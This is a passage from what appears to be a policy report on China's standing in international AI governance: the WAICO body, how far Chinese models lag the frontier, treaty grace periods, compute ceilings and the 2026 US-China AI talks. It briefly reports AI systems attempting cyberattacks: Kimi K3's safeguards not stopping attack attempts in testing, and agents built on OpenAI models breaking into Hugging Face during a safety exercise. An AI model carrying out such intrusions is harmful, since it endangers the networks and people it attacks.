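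WAICO's relation to the UN is less clear than China's speeches suggest. Klerk reports that it will treat the UN as the central platform, whereas *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes it as a push to shape the rules from outside the UN system. Both accounts can be true, since an organisation can support the UN's principles without answering to the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also argued that no "handful of countries" could govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table.

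China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry says China was the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, it has to notify China because China is the depositary, the government that keeps the original treaty and records who has joined. Klerk reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, though this may be only the date of Russia's decree.

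### Votes, dues and classes of member

Whether WAICO ranks its members depends on its voting rules, budget shares and classes of membership. Klerk reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, but neither Klerk nor the official Chinese summaries show whether China has more votes than Lesotho, how much of the budget China pays, or whether founding members have rights that later members will lack.

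These rules matter because a Chinese-led organisation can be open to everyone and still give China a veto. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013 and hosts it in Beijing. More than a hundred countries have joined, including Britain, Germany and France. Each member's share of the votes depends mostly on how much capital it has subscribed, and China's share is about 26 per cent. The biggest decisions, such as changing the bank's capital or electing its president, need at least 75 per cent of the votes, so China alone can block them.

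A development bank has a reason to give larger shareholders more votes, since they provide more of the money. WAICO has no obvious need for shares, and China may well have chosen one vote for each member or decisions by consensus. If it did, the agreement would be the best evidence so far that China is willing to lead an AI body without formal rank. Weighted votes or a guaranteed place for the host on a governing board would be strong evidence against this view, because China would have written a privilege into the first AI treaty it drafted.

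### Influence without extra votes

China would have more influence in WAICO than any other member even if each member had one vote. It hosts the headquarters and has engineers, models and money that most other members lack. If a ministry in Laos or Zambia learns to use AI on Chinese models, with Chinese instructors and safety tests, it will probably find Chinese technical standards the easiest to adopt. The Business Times argues that WAICO doesn't need formal authority to shape how countries use AI.

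The help announced so far is modest. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, along with AI cooperation centres for six regional and other groupings, including the African Union and BRICS. China also plans to bring Mazu, its AI weather-warning system, to 30 countries. Spread evenly, the training places would come to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the more than 130 developing countries in the UN's Group of 77. The cooperation centres could matter more, depending on how much computing power China puts into them.

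The pledges also came from China, so Beijing can decide who gets the places and what they learn, even if WAICO's members are equal on paper. *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* (吳) reports that on the evening of the signing, Wang Yi told Pakistan's foreign minister that China, as a responsible major country, had promoted WAICO so that all states, particularly those of the Global South, could benefit equally. As a provider, China has little reason to call itself a country in need of extra time.

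China may, however, be calling for openness because it is behind. The Strategist quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who says that China wants foreign models, talent, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". If Gao is right, China's interest in equal access could fade if it caught up. The United States took a similar path with patents and copyright in the nineteenth century, when American publishers freely reprinted British books and Congress gave foreign authors protection only in 1891.

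Equal rules can also suit the country that drafts them. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in outer space. It would have bound every member alike, but it did not ban missiles that attack satellites from the ground, and China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile the year before. The United States objected to this omission. An AI treaty could likewise apply the same rules to every state but exclude the systems its drafters chose to leave out.

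### A body with no limits to enforce

Another weakness in the case is that WAICO requires its leader to give up very little. Neither the Chinese ministry's summary nor Klerk's list of tasks includes a compute threshold, inspections of data centres or a ban on any kind of model. Members could use WAICO's money and guidelines to train more people and spread more systems, while Chinese companies trained models as large as their chips allowed. China can therefore treat every state as an equal in such a body without giving up any capability or secrecy.

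A treaty that limited frontier AI would have to settle who sets the ceiling, inspects the data centres and judges violations, which WAICO can avoid. Drafters could give these jobs to an assembly in which every state has one vote, but then countries without large models would be setting limits for the two that have them. China has not said whether it would accept this. Its insistence on an equal right to develop AI could even be used to argue against any ceiling, since a state that hadn't yet built large models might complain that the treaty had taken away its chance to do so.

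The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a well-known example of a ban without ranks. It forbids biological weapons to every member and reserves no seats or exemptions for leading powers. China joined in 1984. But the convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Governments found it easier to agree to equal terms when nobody would check compliance. The United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese promise on AI without inspections, because companies could train a banned model in secret.

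### More members to satisfy

Those who take China's universalism seriously can answer the charge that it merely hides Chinese influence by arguing that China is less free as the leader of an open organisation than it would be on a council of two. On the MIRI council, China would have to persuade only the United States and could veto anything it disliked. In WAICO, it has to keep 37 other governments interested. If each member has one vote, the others can outvote China. They can also leave, or get training and computing power from American or European suppliers instead.

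Developing countries could quote China's own texts against it. If China refused to share a powerful model with Kenya on security grounds, Kenyan diplomats could remind Beijing of its complaints about overstretched national security. China has faced similar pressure in climate talks, where it negotiates alongside other developing countries. At the 2022 conference in Egypt, Gaston Browne, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, argued on behalf of small island states that China and India were major polluters and should pay for climate damage, an argument he could not have made in a council of rich countries and China.

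China's envoy supported the islands' claim for compensation but said that China had no obligation to contribute, and China did not agree to pay. Pressure from many small states can embarrass a large state, and sometimes make it harder for that state to lead, without changing what it does.

The reply is stronger on rule-making than on China's own laboratories. China would have to win over more governments in WAICO than on a council of two before it could impose a rule on anyone else, so the open body is safer for countries worried about a small group deciding for everyone. But WAICO has announced nothing like the inspections and training limits in the MIRI draft, and it therefore offers much less to countries worried about what a Chinese company might build next.

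All four texts were written when nobody was offering China a frontier seat with real powers. The closest thing to an offer was American talk of a "G2" in 2009, which Wen Jiabao rejected, but that was a loose idea with no veto or treaty attached. An actual offer would be a harder test of China's position. China could accept it without breaking any binding commitment, because its statements on AI are policy, not law. But it would then have to explain to WAICO's other members why two countries should decide how far the rest may go with AI.

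## What a delay would be worth to a country months behind the frontier

Extra time to comply with a treaty helps a country only if it can use that time. The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten more years to make cheap refrigerators with CFCs, and their factories could use all ten. In AI, China trails the United States by months. If a treaty limited how capable models could be, a short delay might end before any Chinese company reached the limit, while a long one could let China overtake the countries that had already stopped.

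### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score. By that score, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from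 six to ten for most of 2025, and warned against applying the figure to other abilities.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a slightly longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months. CAISI had kept some of its questions private, so companies could not have prepared for them. It later judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025.

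An average lag can hide a longer one in the most dangerous skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model that beat GLM-5.2. Given 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. If a treaty defined its limit by skills like these, China might be more than seven months away from it.

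Seven months may also understate the gap because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months to the gap, since American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. A ban on further training would leave American companies with their unreleased models, so they would stop at a more advanced level than their public releases show.

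More recent reports disagree about the trend. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, but this is a gap in performance, and even a small one can take months to close. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026, Chinese or not, were 8 points behind on its index, or roughly 5 per cent of a leading model's score, and that this amounted to four months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a projection that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips abroad and American companies were making their models harder to copy.

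The gap in computing power is much wider. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American laboratories have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the American advantage much lower, at about five times. It also estimates that computing costs Chinese companies around 60 per cent more than it would without American sanctions.

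The Institute for Progress calculates that, on past trends, China's sixteenfold disadvantage in computing power should put it about 13 months behind. The lag is only seven months. The institute thinks China recovers half of the 13 months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months of progress. This rough conversion can be used to compare extra chips with extra time.

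### Six months, twelve months, ten years

Suppose a treaty limits AI capability, and the leading countries stop at the limit on the day the treaty takes effect. China is seven months behind and keeps advancing at the usual pace until its grace period ends. Capability can be measured by task length, the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The blogger scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that task length for software doubles about every four months.

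With these assumptions, Chinese models would be able to handle tasks 2 to the power of (delay − lag) ÷ 4 times as long as the limit when the delay ended, with both delay and lag in months. The table also shows other lags because estimates differ.

| China's lag | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.4 times the limit | 4 times | 32 times |
| 7 months | Still below the limit | 2.4 times | 19 times |
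| 9 months | Still below | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| 14 months | Still below | Still below | 5.7 times |

A six-month delay would give China nothing if it were seven months behind the frontier. Its models would still be a month short of the treaty's limit when its duties began, and the treaty would have allowed that much progress even without the delay.

A twelve-month delay would give China five months above the limit. If the leaders had stopped at tasks of ten hours, Chinese models would reach about 24 hours, or 2.4 times the limit. Ten hours is a realistic starting point, since Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that leading closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated a longer doubling time for those models, 5.5 months, which would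 reduce China's multiple to 1.9.

A ten-year delay like the one in the ozone treaty would give China 113 months above the limit. The formula then gives 28 doublings, or a factor of more than 300 million. Nobody expects such a trend to hold for a decade, so this is not a forecast, but it does mean the limit would not constrain China.

A delay that is safe to offer most developing countries may be unsafe to offer China. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country or company would need a couple of years to catch up. A twelve-month grace period for every developing country would leave all of them except China below the limit, so only China would benefit, even if the clause didn't name it.

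China's gain would also depend on whether it could keep using its new models after the delay ended. The MIRI draft allows people to keep using existing AI, so under a similar rule China could run its stronger models for as long as the treaty lasted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a stricter halt that covers deploying frontier systems as well as developing them. Under that version, China would have to switch off any models it had built above the limit, and five extra months of training would be worth very little.

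### With nobody to follow

The calculation relies on the weak assumption that China would keep up its pace after the Americans stopped. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on letting models learn by trial and error, and Chinese companies can copy much of the result more cheaply by distillation.

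ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States in this way. In the worked example, China could still reach the limit in about seven months, because it could learn from American models up to that level. Above the limit it would have nothing to copy, and if it had to rely on its own resources, it might not get any further until month 13 or 14. A twelve-month delay would then be worth nothing, and a two-year delay would give it about six times the limit instead of nineteen. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a company that has copied its way to the limit has better tools for the next step than one that never copied.

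Some Chinese executives share the water-skier view. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and that truly surpassing the leader would be difficult. By contrast, *GLM-5.3*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, doesn't treat distillation as the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

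The next year may help show how much Chinese models depend on copying. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If Chinese models stay about seven months behind anyway, copying mattered less than ChinaTalk thinks, and a grace period would be worth more.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's abundant electricity would not help it much during an American slowdown, because the country lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn that power into useful computing.

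### Why ten years was tolerable for ozone

The ozone treaty could give developing countries a ten-year delay because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and the harm depends on the total that all countries release. A country that uses small amounts adds little to that total, even over another ten years, and the ozone layer still benefits when it stops. The treaty also capped developing countries' use during the delay, so other governments could calculate the most damage it would do.

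A limit on AI capability is meant to prevent a different kind of harm than a limit on CFCs. If models above a certain level are dangerous, the danger comes from the most capable model anywhere, and a single company in a country with a grace period could build it. Restraint by every other country would not offset that danger the way American cuts in CFCs offset emissions from Chinese refrigerators.

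Late compliance would not undo the harm either. 80,000 Hours notes that most leading Chinese companies publish their best models as open weights. Once a company has done that, it can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards, as AISI points out. If a company released a model above the limit this way in the last month of a grace period, people in every country could download it, including those in countries that had stopped.

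Other harms from AI grow with the number of people who use it, such as fraud with cloned voices and the electricity that data centres consume. A grace period for small users would be tolerable here for the same reason as with CFCs. But China would be one of the largest users, so this argument would help Kenya or Laos more than China.

Drafters could still borrow the interim limit from the ozone treaty. China might get two years before the common rule applied, if its companies stayed below a fixed limit somewhat higher than the common one in the meantime. Other countries would know the worst case in advance. China would gain less than from an open-ended delay, but more than from a six-month one.

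### Reports, safeguards and inspections

The value of a delay also depends on which duty is delayed. If an AI treaty required companies to report serious incidents, a year's grace would save Chinese companies some paperwork and deprive other governments of a year of warnings about Chinese models, but it would not make anyone's models more capable. The same is true of outside audits. A delay makes sense for a country that has to write its first AI law and train its first auditors, but China already has binding AI rules, so it would struggle to argue that it needed the time.

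Postponing a duty to build in safeguards would do more harm. When the British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to attack software, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A year's delay would let Chinese companies publish more models like it, and the downloaded copies would still be in use after the duty took effect.

Inspections would have to start at the same time as the cap they enforce. If the cap applied to China at once but inspectors arrived a year later, other countries would have only China's word that it was complying. A Chinese negotiator who couldn't get a delay on the cap might therefore ask for one on inspections. That request would sound technical, but a government that meant to cheat could gain almost as much from it. Even an honest government might want the delay, to keep foreigners out of its data centres for another year.

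### A freeze or an equal ceiling

If a treaty limited computing power instead of capability, China's prospects would depend less on the starting date than on whether the treaty froze each country at its present level or set one ceiling for all.

Under a freeze, the United States would keep its 16-fold advantage, or fivefold on the lower estimate, while the treaty lasted. A grace period would let China add chips before its own freeze began, but a year is a short time to do so. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre, which would use about the output of a large nuclear reactor, allows twelve months for construction, although one developer finished a leading facility in about four.

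A ceiling on computing power that was the same for every country would leave China headroom. If the ceiling matched the present American level, the United States would have to stop adding computing power, while China could increase its own sixteenfold. If, for illustration, China doubled its computing power every year, that would take four years. By the rough conversion from computing power to time, those four doublings would be worth 13 months of progress, almost twice China's present lag. Unlike a grace period, this headroom would not expire on a fixed date.

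Japan's naval diplomacy between the wars is a precedent for preferring a ceiling to a freeze. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had. When the powers negotiated again in London in 1935, Japan demanded a common upper limit for all three navies rather than more time to comply, and it left the conference in January 1936 when the others refused.

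The height of the ceiling matters as much as whether it is the same for every country. Epoch AI estimates, in figures it labels speculative, that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025 and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per training run, Alibaba could use almost seven times as much computing as it did for Qwen3-Max, while xAI would have to cut its largest run by four-fifths. Under the much lower ceiling in the MIRI draft, both runs would be illegal, and China would have no room to train larger models.

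Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a ceiling on computing power, because companies would still find better data and algorithms. That could favour China, whose researchers lead the world in making models more efficient, according to AI Under Heaven. ChinaTalk questions this, because companies with more chips can run more experiments. American companies would keep that advantage if the ceiling limited each training run but not the total number of chips.

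China could ask for an equal ceiling without calling itself a developing country, and the request would fit its 2023 call for equal rules much better than a grace period would. If China most wants headroom, its negotiators could get a better result by insisting on equality than by claiming special treatment.

### Chips or secrecy instead of time

Headroom is only useful if China can get the chips to use it. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027, despite US restrictions on their sale. Chinese chips are improving, but Epoch AI says their software is buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

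A promise of chips could therefore be worth more to China than a delay. If a treaty let Chinese companies buy enough chips to quadruple their computing power, they would gain six and a half months by the rough conversion, close to their entire present lag. If the treaty also set a strict capability limit, they could not use the chips to exceed it, but they could still serve many more customers with their existing models. Those benefits would continue long after a grace period expired.

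However, Beijing does not want American chips on just any terms. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect China's own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. It would have even more reason to hesitate if the chips stopped working without regular foreign approval, as they might in the later phase of Belfield's plan. China might prefer access to the machines that make chips, which would make it less dependent on foreign suppliers, but the machines would do little for its AI companies in the first year or two.

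Lighter inspection would be of more doubtful value to China. Scher and colleagues' draft requires constant inspection at first, which they hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce. China might want less inspection because its companies have trade secrets to protect, and the government might not want Americans to see exactly how short of chips those companies are. But China also has to worry about a secret American project, because the United States, with a seven-month lead and perhaps 16 times the computing power, could gain more from a few months of cheating than China could. If lighter inspection at home meant lighter inspection of American data centres too, China would probably be better off with strict rules for both.

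## Whether other states would grant China the standing it asked for

Other governments would have to agree to whatever standing China asked for. The United States would have to consent to a frontier seat beside it, while countries that had to comply sooner than China, or share limited aid with it, would have to tolerate its receiving developing-country terms. No negotiation has tested either request. But Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026, and developing countries have decades of practice dealing with a China much stronger than they are.

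### Two AI powers start talking

The first summit took place in Beijing in mid-May. On 14 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Five days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks, according to *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* in The Straits Times.

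Guo also called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" in the English version of his remarks in People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In its policy papers, China avoids saying which class of AI state it belongs to, but here a government spokesman put it in a class with only the United States. American negotiators could quote him if China later asked for extra time as a developing country.

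The American written record from May is thinner. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year and new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. Relations over AI were also poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

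The two sides probably came together more out of fear than respect. Anthropic had just limited the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. In DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype, then began to worry that American companies would build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Paul Triolo, another contributor, suggests that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. That arrangement would make China safer but give it no say over what American companies built.

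### One dialogue with two names

The September summit in Washington produced the only AI commitments that both governments have put in writing. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Both the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) include these details.

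The two governments use different names for their dialogue. The White House calls it the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and says the two leaders agreed to use that term, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Guo did the same on 28 September and added that the UN should have a central role in AI governance. The difference is harmless in a fact sheet, but in a treaty the two governments would have to agree on one wording for far more contentious terms, such as "leading AI state".

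Xi spoke to Trump in Washington as a peer. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said both countries have "strong AI capabilities" and should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". The last phrase reads like a complaint about American chip controls, though Xi did not name them.

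Neither side has explained much about the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Triolo told VOA, the US government's overseas broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own AI companies disclose serious incidents to it. The two sides could then decide how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. One likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country.

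Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the same report that these limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He thinks cooperation is harder because China, though behind the United States, is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent set out American aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He spoke of showing how "two nations" can reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", but also warned against illusions about their differences. Bessent was describing China as a partner with responsibilities of its own. Exchanging testing methods would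 give each side some insight into the other's laboratories, but no power to stop the other from releasing a model.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes it. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version but much more general.

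When Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their written accounts. The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity, but the firm version of it comes from one American official. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

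Trump was vaguer still. He said he and Xi favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", but when a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington he announced "joint guardrails" without describing them. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

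| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government talks on AI (May) | Bessent announced them; the fact sheet omits them | Foreign ministry confirmed them |
| Dialogue and incident channel (September) | In the fact sheet | Xinhua announced the same terms |
| The term "super intelligence" (September) | Both leaders agreed to it | Xinhua and the foreign ministry say "AI" |
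| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent described an agreement | Xi spoke of human control in general |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump announced them, without definitions | Xi urged joint work against security risks |

AsiaOne lists two unfinished issues for Trump and Xi's December meeting at the G20 summit, both about trade: cuts in import duties and the fate of the tariff truce. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). By late November, neither government had shown any sign of planning to bring up China's rank in a future AI agreement.

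### New chip limits three days before the summit

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies have been renting computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, was still the best chip China could buy under licence. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of them and were probably many years behind in making their own, AsiaOne reported.

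Bessent also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because Chinese models were dangerous, and claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That is wrong on the public record. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July. But the claim shows that a senior American official sees the United States as the defender and China as the source of the threat. An official who holds that view would find it hard to justify giving China a veto.

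Trump is a more basic obstacle because he does not want anyone to have such a veto. He said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He would presumably reject the MIRI draft because it bans the largest training runs, even if the United States held the only seat on the council.

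### Recognition or risk management

American officials now say openly that China is the second AI power. Trump told reporters that no other country is close to the United States and China, and Bessent has referred to "two AI superpowers," wording that Chinese diplomats might welcome. But acknowledging China's capability requires no concession from the United States, whereas a frontier seat would give China authority over American companies. Nothing the two governments confirmed in 2026 comes close to that.

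Observers in both countries have described the relationship in similar terms. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, predicts that future engagement will focus on managing tensions and limiting risks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) is more optimistic about long-term cooperation, but describes the May meeting as only moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks.

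A government can try to slow a rival down and still accept its rank, so the chip controls are weaker evidence against recognition than they first appear. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a joint export control committee to keep advanced computers and other technology from the Soviet Union, yet Washington still negotiated arms limits with Moscow as an equal.

The Soviet case also shows that a hotline can come before a larger agreement. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Four years later they submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which gave both a privileged place. Someone who expects China to get a frontier seat could argue that the AI channel is now where the hotline was in 1963.

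The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence link since 2008, but neither led to shared authority over anything. When the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the call. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany, Japan and others. The United States and China both fear hackers and terrorists with powerful AI models, but neither has said it wants to stop third countries from training large ones.

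So far the talks look like risk management between rivals, though their language gives China some recognition. That could change after a serious accident, or if Chinese companies caught up and American officials concluded that they could no longer win the race. As long as Trump believes that "whoever wins SI wins", he has little reason to share control with the country in second place.

Congress is another obstacle. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In 1999 the Senate voted down the nuclear test ban, even though it favoured the United States more than most arms agreements do. Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, but the Democrats would not necessarily be friendlier to a deal with China. Charles Schumer, their Senate leader, called Trump's Shenzhen summit with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment", according to The Korea Times.

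### American objections to a late start for China

The United States would probably resist giving China developing-country terms even more strongly than giving it a seat. In July 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign a climate agreement limiting its own emissions unless developing countries took on scheduled limits in the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2023 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 0 for a bill that would have required American diplomats to oppose the developing-country label for China, but the bill did not become law.

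American governments have nevertheless accepted a later schedule for China when they had something to gain. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27, although China makes its first cut ten years after the United States. American chemical companies had developed substitutes and wanted to sell them. The senators attached a declaration that China was not a developing country, but it did not change China's schedule.

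An AI treaty is unlikely to offer American companies a similar gain. Chinese delay in refrigeration meant that a foreign market opened later than it might have. But the two countries are racing to develop AI, and a grace period of a year or more could let Chinese models overtake American ones whose development had stopped. The United States could more easily agree to a smaller Chinese contribution to the treaty's budget, or to help with monitoring equipment, because neither would make it fall behind.

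### Island states ask China to pay

After the three-way summit in Shenzhen, Putin said that the United States, Russia and China held "joint responsibility for maintaining international peace", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said of the declaration's criticism of international courts, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer", according to a Reuters story in The Korea Times. Many developing countries would say the same of a great-power deal on AI, but it is unclear whether they would hold it against China.

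Some developing countries have already challenged China's claim to be one of them. At the 2022 climate conference, Gaston Browne asked China and India to pay for climate damage. He was speaking for an alliance of 39 small island and low-lying states, several of which could lose much of their territory to the sea. These states care more about a country's emissions than about whether it is classed as developing.

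The challenge did not split the larger bloc. The "Group of 77 and China", which Pakistan chaired that year, formally requested a loss and damage fund and directed the request at developed countries. The conference agreed to create the fund but left open who would pay. A year later in Dubai, governments urged developed countries to contribute and encouraged others to do so voluntarily. The United Arab Emirates, which also counts as developing under the climate convention, pledged $100 million there, while China pledged nothing.

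Many developing countries have their own reason to tolerate China calling itself a developing country. If rich countries could remove China from the class because it had become too strong, they might remove Brazil, India or Malaysia next. Keeping the class intact protects all of them, even those that think China should pay. This would help China in AI talks as long as its special terms took nothing away from the others. A fund with a fixed number of chips would not meet that condition, because any chip given to Alibaba would be unavailable to a university in Nairobi.

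The 2009 Copenhagen climate conference is closer to the case of a small council. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, asked for a new protocol that could eventually bind the larger developing countries, and China and India opposed it. In the final hours, Barack Obama settled the Copenhagen Accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Several governments that were not in that meeting objected, including Tuvalu, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, so the full conference took note of the accord instead of adopting it.

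The anger at China over the Copenhagen Accord did not last. Well over a hundred countries later associated themselves with the accord, and Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026. Those three were easy for Beijing to win over, since their quarrel is mostly with Washington. Three other developing countries had also joined China in the Copenhagen deal, which made it look less like a pact between two major powers.

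### Resentment of the nuclear five

Developing countries have complained about the NPT's two classes of states for more than half a century, and they usually direct the complaint at all five nuclear-weapon states, including China. When the treaty's review conference failed in 2015, South Africa's delegate, Abdul Samad Minty, said the NPT had degenerated into minority rule and compared it to apartheid. South Africa had already joined China in the BRICS group of emerging economies, at China's invitation.

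In July 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. All five nuclear-weapon states boycotted the negotiations. China says it shares the aim of a world without nuclear weapons, but it has not joined the treaty, and it votes with the other four against the yearly General Assembly resolutions that support it. This puts China at odds with most developing countries on the ban.

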